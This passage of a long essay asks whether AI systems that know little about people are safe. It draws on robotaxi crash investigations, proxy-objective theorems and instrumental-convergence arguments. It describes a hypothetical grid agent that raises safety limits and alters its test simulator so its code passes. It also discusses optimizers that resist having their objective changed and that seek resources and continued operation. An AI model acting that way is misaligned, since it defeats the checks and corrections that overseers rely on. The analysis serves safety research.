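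A force limit also needs a mechanism to enforce it. Sanderson and colleagues (1986) mention an American manufacturer that had developed a system to reverse the robot's motion when it meets an unexpected obstruction. The shape of the tool also matters, since a needle concentrates a small force on a tiny area. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests at the German Aerospace Center in which a robot struck lamb tissue and artificial skin, in some cases with a screwdriver, a knife or a needle. With collision detection switched off, the robot drove tools deep into the soft tissue.

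The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an experiment on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 volunteers, at 29 points on the body, until each one said the pressure had begun to hurt. The robot receives only a table of these limits and has no information about what pain is.

### Where the knowledge about people sits

None of these methods requires a robot to represent what people believe or want. Factory robots are therefore good evidence for part of the case for ignorance, because they show that a machine can work near people in reasonable safety without the knowledge it would need to manipulate them. But a caged robot is safer than the 1979 machine because somebody knew that people take short cuts and climb over rails, and built the fence accordingly, not because the robot has less information about people.

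Knowledge of this kind is fixed when the fence is installed. Urada's barrier was safe for people who used the gate, and the post in the 1984 plant was safe as long as nobody stood behind the arm. When workers did something the designers had not foreseen, the robot could not adjust. This happens often during maintenance, which may be part of the reason maintenance accounts for the largest share of the deaths.

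A cage also works only if its builders know everywhere the machine can reach. An arm bolted to the floor has a fixed reach, and Sanderson and colleagues suggest painting its full range of motion on the floor so workers can see it. Nobody could do the same for the strongest version of the copper designer, which invents new processes and builds the plants itself. Its designers would have to guard against the effects of plans they had not thought of.

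Even factories are starting to remove the fences around their robots. Layne expects growing numbers of mobile robots and of collaborative robots, which are built to work alongside people, and he writes that these robots must be able to predict human movements. A distance rule, which stops the robot whenever someone comes close, makes such predictions unnecessary. This is tolerable in a factory where people approach a few times an hour, but a driverless car that followed the rule would hardly move on a busy street.

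## Robotaxis and the people they fail to recognise

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, pass within a few feet of people all day in city traffic, so their software has to estimate who is about to step off the kerb. It makes these estimates many times a second and records them. After a crash, investigators can often use these records to find when the software lost track of the person.

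### From sensor to brake

A driverless car processes sensor data in stages. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses. Software groups these measurements into objects and records each object's past positions as a track, which gives its speed and heading. Another program labels the object as a vehicle, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown. A prediction program uses the label and the track to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and speed that avoid those places, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan.

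The system can fail to account for a person at any of these stages. A parked van may hide her from the sensors. The software may label her as something else, or drop her track and start a new one without a speed. It may label her correctly and still predict the wrong path. Designers also limit how hard the software may brake, so a correct warning can come too late for the permitted braking to prevent a collision. An early error is hard to undo, since the car can still hit her even if every later stage works as designed.

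### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

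| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
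| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software first detected her when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in roughly 135 feet without braking harder than Uber allowed.

The car did not brake for Herzberg, who was walking steadily towards its path, because the software discarded her track each time it changed her label. Without the earlier measurements in that track, it had no estimate of her speed, so it predicted her movement from what objects with the new label usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still.

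Correctly labelling someone a pedestrian might not have been enough. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross only if it labelled her a pedestrian continuously and measured her speed. Yet Uber's test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the block, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare employees for such crossings.

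The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber permitted, and the software was also designed to wait one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car did not warn the driver during that second. The software then sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of a collision. The driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

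The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The gap in the software was therefore one of the causes, and any of several other safeguards might have saved her.

One such safeguard was the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. Uber's software switched it off, partly because the two companies' radar systems interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's own simulation used software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Both results deserve some caution, because Volvo assumed that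 its sensors worked perfectly and Uber was testing revised software on a crash its engineers already knew about.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In the next case, the car labelled the pedestrian correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. It had nobody inside and belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from a partly redacted study that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, measures time in seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched the woman.

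The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. The woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal, about 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software predicted that she would clear the robotaxi's lane in time, and the robotaxi kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed it. She did clear the lane, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan now indicated a possible collision, but the software did not take this into account.

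The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software lost its steady track of her less than a second later. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 21.5 feet away. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car sped up slightly. It sent a braking command only in the last quarter of a second, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

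A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. The software had registered a blow to the side of the car, so it began to pull over to the kerb, which was meant to clear the road and make a further crash less likely. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman some 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not label or track them. It stopped the car because a wheel was slipping against her body, which it treated as a fault in the car's own movement. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

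Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent blamed this second movement on software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and got out to look, or at least not driven on.

People had the information that the car lacked. In January 2024, Cruise filed a law firm's review of the accident with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). According to notes quoted in the review, one remote operator had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Staff were connected within about five seconds, but the car did not wait for them. Koopman argues that it should have needed a person's permission to move after hitting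 something it could not identify. The woman survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident. Company staff had failed to point out the dragging when they first briefed the state.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Two crashes can show how software fails, but not how often. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses these reports only as background because they are not adjusted for miles driven, so a company with many crashes may simply have many cars.

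Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, both led by Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano. Over the first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury than human drivers, and a 55 percent lower rate of crashes reported to the police. The later comparison covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

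Every such percentage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. People often don't report minor collisions to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so a raw comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are. Researchers correct for this by estimating the number of unreported crashes, but if their estimate is too high, Waymo looks safer than it is. They also have to compare similar roads, because a motorway has far fewer pedestrians per mile than central San Francisco. The human average is a low standard in one respect, because it includes people who are drunk or driving old cars.

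Insurance claims avoid the problem of missing police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general. They were still 90 percent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety systems, so old cars explain little of the gap. However, liability claims partly reflect who was at fault, so they don't count everyone who got hurt.

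Waymo's claim about pedestrians is even stronger. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a spokesperson said the company's cars have injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives Waymo's figure as a 92 percent reduction, which is about the same.

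Because such injuries are rare, chance has a large effect on the percentage. Suppose human drivers would have injured 37 pedestrians over some distance and robotaxis injured 3. That is a 92 percent reduction, but with so few injuries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 98 percent. Even the lower end would be a great improvement. More miles narrow the range, and Waymo had passed 200 million by February 2026, but they do not correct a badly chosen human benchmark.

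### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

A fleet of cars can have a low injury rate and still repeat the same mistake. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be about to cross, including children nobody can see yet. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven past such buses 23 times in Austin and nine times in Atlanta by late January 2026. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

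Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the school bus violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This doesn't prove that any children were hurt, and Waymo said in January that the Austin cases had involved no collisions.

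In one of these cases, the car could draw on a human's knowledge, but that failed too. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and asked a remote worker, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

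Later that month, a Waymo car hit a girl on her way into an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Land Line, she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Its own model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

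That comparison starts when the girl became visible, and presumably has the human driver also going 17 mph. A driver who expected children to run out between the cars might already have slowed down. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, especially when pupils arrive and leave.

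### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, two with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). For months Tesla asked regulators to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential. Fuller descriptions released in May 2026 showed that remote human drivers had been controlling the cars in two of the crashes, which hit a metal fence and a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also describes clipped mirrors and a dog that survived being hit.

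The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reports that a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in September 2026, and that a rider said they had sought medical care. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes related to the allegation and estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved. Without comparable mileage data, these reports cannot show whether Tesla's cars are more or less dangerous to pedestrians than Waymo's.

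### Whether knowing more about people prevents injury

Both reconstructed crashes involved missing or wrong knowledge of people, but more knowledge of human behaviour was not the only thing that might have prevented them. In Tempe, a cruder program might have done better if it had kept Herzberg's past positions and assumed that she would carry on in the same direction. Uber's software instead used rules about how vehicles and bicycles usually move, in place of the evidence of how she was actually moving. In San Francisco, the software accelerated towards the woman on the basis of a correct forecast of her walk. Once it lost track of her, it needed to retain the information that a person had just been there and was probably still close by.

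The Santa Monica case is better evidence for knowing more about people. No sensor could have detected the girl while she was hidden, so only some knowledge of what children do outside a school could have given the car a reason to approach more slowly. A car needs the same sort of knowledge near a stopped school bus. It could get that knowledge from a simple rule, such as a lower speed near schools at certain hours, in which case the people who wrote the rule would have predicted what children do.

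Waymo's record fits the view that better prediction protects pedestrians, but it cannot isolate the effect of prediction, because Waymo's cars also have sensors facing in every direction, are never driven drunk, and operate only where the company chooses. To measure the benefit of prediction alone, researchers would have to compare the same car with and without it, which they could do in a simulator but not safely on a busy street.

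Most of the useful knowledge in these cases is about where people will move. Like the ore cart, a car comes closer to needing a model of minds when it has to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed it. Driving is therefore a reason to let machines learn something about people, but much less of a reason to teach them how to deceive anyone.

We can learn little from crash data about systems that make wider plans. A robotaxi chooses how to steer, brake and accelerate, and its harms appear quickly as collisions that researchers can count. The copper designer could send sulphur dioxide over a town for years, and none of the harm would appear as a collision. Researchers can compare Waymo with people who drive similar streets, but they have no such baseline for a machine that invents industrial processes. A good record over past miles also doesn't rule out a new fault that reaches every car at once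 through a software update.

Robotaxi designers also build their software to avoid people, so recognising a pedestrian can make the car brake. Better recognition would not restrain the copper designer in the same way, because its objective includes only the cost of the copper.

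## Why leaving people out of an objective is not neutral

The copper designer's objective does not mention the air over the town, but when clean air and cheap copper compete for the same resources, a hard enough search for cheap copper uses up the clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for proxy objectives, which capture only part of what their designers care about.

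### Dividing ten units between copper and clean air

Suppose a plant has ten units of electricity. It uses x units to make copper and y units to clean the smoke, so x + y cannot exceed 10. The people in the town care about both, and the following formula gives how well off they are:

True value = √x + √y

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of copper or clean air helps less than the one before. The plant starts with one unit on copper and nine on clean air. The company then puts an optimizer in charge of the plant, with x alone as its proxy objective.

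| Copper (x) | Clean air (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the optimizer makes people better off, because they had plenty of clean air and very little copper. True value peaks at an even split, but the optimizer continues past that point because its own score rises by one with every unit it moves. At nine units of copper, people are only as well off as they were at the start. The tenth unit lowers true value by 0.84, which is more than the total gain from the start to the even split.

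An engineer who checked on the town after each of the first four steps would have seen an improvement every time. A survey of plants making one to five units would also find that copper and wellbeing rise together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that such a correlation does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize what people want. The survey covers only choices plants have already made, but the optimizer is looking for a choice outside that range.

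How bad the end is depends on the formula. Adding the square roots treats copper as a partial substitute for air. If people need both, multiplying the square roots is more realistic. True value then rises from 3 at the start to 5 at the even split and falls to 0 at the end.

### When the unnamed things go to their minimum

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has any number of attributes, which are features people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute always uses up some of what the constraint allows. The proxy objective depends on some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. An optimizer gradually changes the world until its proxy score is as close as possible to the highest attainable.

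Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the optimizer has finished and some clean air is left. It could raise its score by giving up a little of that air to free electricity for making more copper, so it had not finished. The same argument works for any omitted attribute and any proxy that always rises with the attributes it names. The optimizer only has to find out that turning off the cleaning equipment leaves more electricity for the furnace. It doesn't have to know what clean air is or that anyone breathes it.

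Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a final state of this kind need not be bad. In the copper example, suppose the cleaning equipment is fixed to always use at least four units. The optimizer would stop at six units of copper and four of clean air, with a true value of 4.45, and the town would be better off than before. Any minimum above one unit would also leave the town better off.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which people can lose without limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. More precisely, for every level of true value, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means closed and bounded. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any given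 level, however low. The copper example doesn't meet the second condition, because clean air can't fall below zero, so people lose at most 0.84.

A sufficient condition for compactness uses a ratio that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. This is how much people gain from a little more of an attribute, divided by how much of the shared constraint the increase uses up. Roughly, the condition holds if each attribute matters less and less as people get more of it, with its sensitivity falling towards zero. At the start of the copper example, copper's sensitivity is 0.5 and clean air's is about 0.17, so moving a unit to copper is worth it. At nine units of copper, the two values are reversed.

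They also apply the model to a website that recommends posts. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of their interactions, the variety of what they see and the wellbeing of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and interaction quality, leaving out variety and community wellbeing, which is the hardest of the four to measure. True value rises, levels off and then falls. The eventual fall happens whichever two attributes the designers include. These curves come from equations, not from a real website, so they show what the assumptions imply but not how often real websites meet them.

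### Holding the rest still, or changing the objective

The same model also contains two ways to avoid this harm. One is to require the optimizer to keep every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, which makes every gain in a suitable proxy a real gain. In the copper example, this rule would keep the plant at one unit of copper, because all ten units of electricity are already in use. The rule would do more good at a plant that began with one unit of electricity on copper, five on clean air and four unused. There the optimizer could raise copper to five without taking anything from clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine keep many unlisted things unchanged.

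People could instead check the world at regular intervals and either turn the optimizer off or give it a new proxy, which should be whatever they currently care about most, given the resources it takes. The company would ask for copper until the plant reached five units, and then stop. This works only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world much between checks, and doesn't hinder people from changing its objective. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of clean air for a trace of copper, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.

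### Objectives that mention everything

A longer objective, written to include what was left out, can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than what they really want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth, earlier that year, criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxy objectives that leave something out.

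Cross and colleagues show that this kind of proxy can also be catastrophic. In a separate result, they examine how many mistakes an objective can contain before optimizing it leads to the worst possible state. Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches.

| Switches | People's score | Faulty objective's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
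| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The faulty objective is right about three of the four states, yet a perfect optimizer would still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no state perfect, one wrong score can always lead a perfect optimizer to the worst state. It takes more errors when people consider many states perfect. With 100 states, 30 of them perfect, a faulty objective would have to mark down all 30 and give the top score to the worst state, which makes 31 errors.

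These theorems show that a dangerous objective could pass a test of its average accuracy, but not that training would produce one. An objective is much less likely to be wrong about the crash if engineers check that case first. The result is still discouraging for systems unaware of people, because adding a few terms about human welfare to an objective does not make it safe to optimize without limit.

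### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of what people want

The objective in the copper example was partly right, since people did want copper. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that contain no information about what people want, and compares two ways a machine can be ignorant.

An uninformed policy is a way of behaving that contains no information about the world or people's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network with random settings. It falls over and lies there, which helps nobody and does little damage. They call the best average result such a policy can achieve the contemporary value, because it is roughly what people had before anyone switched the machine on.

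An uninformed objective contains no information about the world or people's wishes, but the machine that pursues it can know the world very well. A superintelligent robot told to maximize the score that a random network gives to camera images would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images. The resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The primordial value is the best average result from optimizing an uninformed objective.

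Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the primordial and contemporary values. They assume, but do not prove, that the gap between these values is large in the situations they have in mind, and they explain why this is plausible. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives further reasons. People have spent a long time improving their surroundings, and still do. They also evolved to suit conditions they did not choose, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. The present world therefore fits human needs far better than an arbitrary arrangement of the same matter would.

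In the follow-up, Marklund and colleagues distinguish this kind of damage from malice. People who cut down a rainforest do not intend to harm the animals in it, and the animals probably fare better than if people had set out to torture them. A capable machine with an uninformed objective would likewise do less harm than one built to produce whatever people like least, but it could still undo most of what makes the world livable.

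The untrained robot is harmless because it doesn't know how to affect the world. A robot that does know how isn't restrained by its ignorance of what people want. STEM AI would still be an expert in physics and engineering, so it would have most of the knowledge that makes an uninformed objective dangerous.

The copper designer's objective contains some information about people. Somebody chose copper because people want it, and the prices of land and fuel reflect what other people would pay for them. An optimizer that has to buy its land therefore takes some account of the farmers on it. That information would stop mattering if it could take the land without paying.

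### How much an objective would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues also calculate how much information about people's wishes an objective needs if a highly capable optimizer is to stay above the catastrophe threshold:

Information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

The information is measured in bits. D measures how far the threshold lies above the results of optimizing an uninformed objective, and it is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. Each outcome has some chance that a capable optimizer could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the optimizer might face. The highest of these chances is p.

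The factor 1/p arises because the designers write the objective before they know what will be possible. If every outcome lies in one of 1,000 drawers and only one drawer will open, the optimizer will take the outcome in that drawer that scores highest on its objective. The designers don't know which drawer will open, so the top-scoring outcome has to be acceptable in most of them. If knowing about one drawer doesn't help predict what is in the others, the designers need about 1,000 times as much information as they would for a single drawer.

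Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an uninformed objective yields at most 0.01 on the same scale. D is then about 2.3 bits, so 1,000 drawers require about 2,300 bits, which would fit in a couple of sentences. A billion drawers would require about 290 megabytes. Designers could supply that much data, but all of it would have to be information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers. Their example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, in charge of an electricity grid. Describing one future of the grid might take terabytes, and the designers might need acceptable futures for millions or billions of situations. But D depends on how rare acceptable futures are, not on how long it takes to describe one. Even if an uninformed objective yielded only a billionth instead of a hundredth, D would rise only from 2.3 bits to about 14. D would reach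 terabytes only if acceptable futures were so rare that picking one out took about as much information as writing it down in full.

The proof also needs strong conditions. What people want must be unrelated to which outcomes are possible, and each outcome's value must be independent of every other's. Under the second condition, an optimizer that learned people dislike a poisoned river would learn nothing about whether they dislike a poisoned lake. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove another version in which outcomes fall into groups. Learning the value of one outcome then reveals the value of its whole group, but nothing about other groups.

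They argue that grouping would not help much, because a group would be about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable optimizer could almost always reach some future in which the river is clean, but could rarely reach one particular future specified in every detail. For a group that broad, p would be close to 1, so the factor 1/p would have almost no effect. They leave a fuller treatment of this kind of learning to later work.

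In the grid example, the agent's objective counts power cuts and checks whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most of the power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent therefore raises the limits, which reduces the count, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout, even if the agent knows nothing about the people who use the electricity. Designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but they would have to think of the others too.

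### Stopping before the maximum

Less capable optimizers do better in the same model. Marklund and colleagues start the optimizer from the harmless uninformed policies and penalize it more the further it moves from them, so that it moves only a little. They prove that even a tiny amount of information about people's wishes can then produce a better result than having no AI, as long as some of the harmless policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the copper example, the right amount of optimization takes the plant to five units and no further.

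The theorem guarantees that a suitable objective and limit exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them, and a limit that suits one task could be too loose for another. Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or when they stop training early. A limited system also misses the best results, so it is unclear whether developers would accept such limits as capability grows.

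Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer that picked from the top half of the plant's ten whole-number settings would make between six and ten units of copper. The average true value would be 4.05, slightly above the starting value of 4, compared with 3.16 for the full optimizer. It would still have a one in five chance of picking ten units.

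### Plans drawn at random

Rob Bensinger makes a similar informal argument in MIRI's 2023 post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a way to run a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

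His first reason is that a plan that can achieve something so difficult usually involves gaining knowledge and abilities that could be used for many other dangerous things. Second, plans are more likely to work if they also gather resources and remove threats. Third, people are both resources and threats, because they are made of useful material, depend on air and water that have other uses, and might build a rival machine. He thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves, whether or not the machine that finds them dislikes anybody or is aware of itself.

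A plan can achieve a technological goal whether or not people are alive afterwards. Bensinger's test therefore works like an uninformed objective, but he offers no proof and allows that some successful plans are harmless. He also admits in a footnote that drawing plans at random is not a particularly good approximation of how machine-learning systems work.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* sees no reason why deadly plans should outnumber harmless ones among those that succeed. The objection has some force, because steps such as seizing a power station make a plan longer, and Bensinger's random draw favours short plans. His argument works only if the goal is so hard that few short plans reach it without such steps.

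The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects in the same thread that training does not pick systems at random, and that training on human data makes a network learn somewhat like people do. Another commenter replies that training still draws from a range of possible systems, with a different bias. Pope's point about human data is a reason to worry less about language models, but not about STEM AI, because its developers would deliberately remove that data. STEM AI's plans would then resemble human plans less, so Bensinger's comparison would fit it better than it fits ChatGPT.

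The thought experiment also has someone press a button and carry out the plan without reading it. But a mining company that received a plan to flood a valley could read it and turn it down.

### Tasks that escape

All of these arguments depend on assumptions that many real tasks do not meet. A Go program takes nothing from anyone by winning, because it can only choose moves on a board. A system that searches for mathematical proofs on a fixed number of computers also takes nothing from anyone, but if it could acquire more computers, it would compete with people for electricity.

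Even when a task uses something people need, the optimizer may have no reason to take more of it. For example, when sulphuric acid sells well, the cheapest copper plant is also a clean one, because it captures its sulphur dioxide to make the acid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case by assuming that more of one good thing always reduces how much of the others is possible.

The worst results also require strong optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes research on proxies that equal the true goal plus an error. Selecting only the highest scores stays useful if extreme scores come mostly from very good results, but becomes useless and can then turn harmful if they come mostly from very large errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise concludes that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. But mild damage needs very little optimization.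 A copper designer choosing furnaces from a catalogue will leave out the capture equipment if that saves money.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to objectives that score only outcomes. A system trained to copy human engineers is scored on its actions, so it would not score higher by inventing an extreme way to cut costs. The theorem also doesn't settle how a system behaves when developers train it for a limited time and then stop changing it, as they do with most AI systems today. Such a system may not be optimizing any objective once people are using it, though some researchers worry that it could behave as if it were.

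An objective that people can revise also avoids this problem, if they notice the damage in time and the optimizer lets them act on it. An engineer who reads the drawings of a polluting smelter and adds equipment to capture the pollution is revising the objective by hand. Reading drawings is slow, so this works for a design on paper but much less well for a machine that builds its own plants.

Finally, the company could ask for five units of copper instead of as much copper as possible. Theorem 1 would no longer apply, because the score would stop rising at five units and the optimizer would gain nothing by taking the remaining clean air. But it would have no reason to spare the air either, since a plant making ten units would meet the target equally well. And if the optimizer could not be sure it had made five units, making a few more would raise the odds that it had met the target.

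## Taking resources from people to whom the agent is indifferent

The optimizer in the copper plant could only decide how to divide the plant's ten units of electricity. A more capable optimizer might look for an eleventh unit outside the plant, for instance in the cable that supplies the town. It would have a reason to do this even if its objective didn't include the town or the cable, because more electricity would let it make more copper.

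### From informal argument to theorem

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace it to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work on "basic AI drives". He argued that most highly capable systems would have reason to keep running, keep their current goals and gather resources, whatever those goals were. Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012. His best-known example is an AI that makes paperclips. It would make fewer if somebody destroyed it or changed its goal, and more if it had more metal. The same reasoning applies to abstract goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove a conjecture about prime numbers might use up the Earth to build computers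 for the search.

Philosophers dispute parts of the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Others accept that resources are useful but don't expect harm to result. Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave people alone. Hall and Waser expected such machines to behave ethically because they would benefit from cooperation and trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to identify the assumptions behind these predictions.

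### Regions, resources and lunches

Their model contains one optimizer, which they call an agent, and a universe divided into regions. Each region is in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state from its current state and that action.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and another rule determines what resources it gets back. Resources include energy, matter, machines and techniques. A furnace counts as a resource, for example, because owning one makes new actions possible. Halting requires no resources, so the agent can always leave a region alone.

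When the agent finishes, each region's final state receives a score, and the agent's utility is the sum:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to a region H if H's score is the same whatever state H ends up in. A forest, a city and bare rock in H would all add the same amount to the total.

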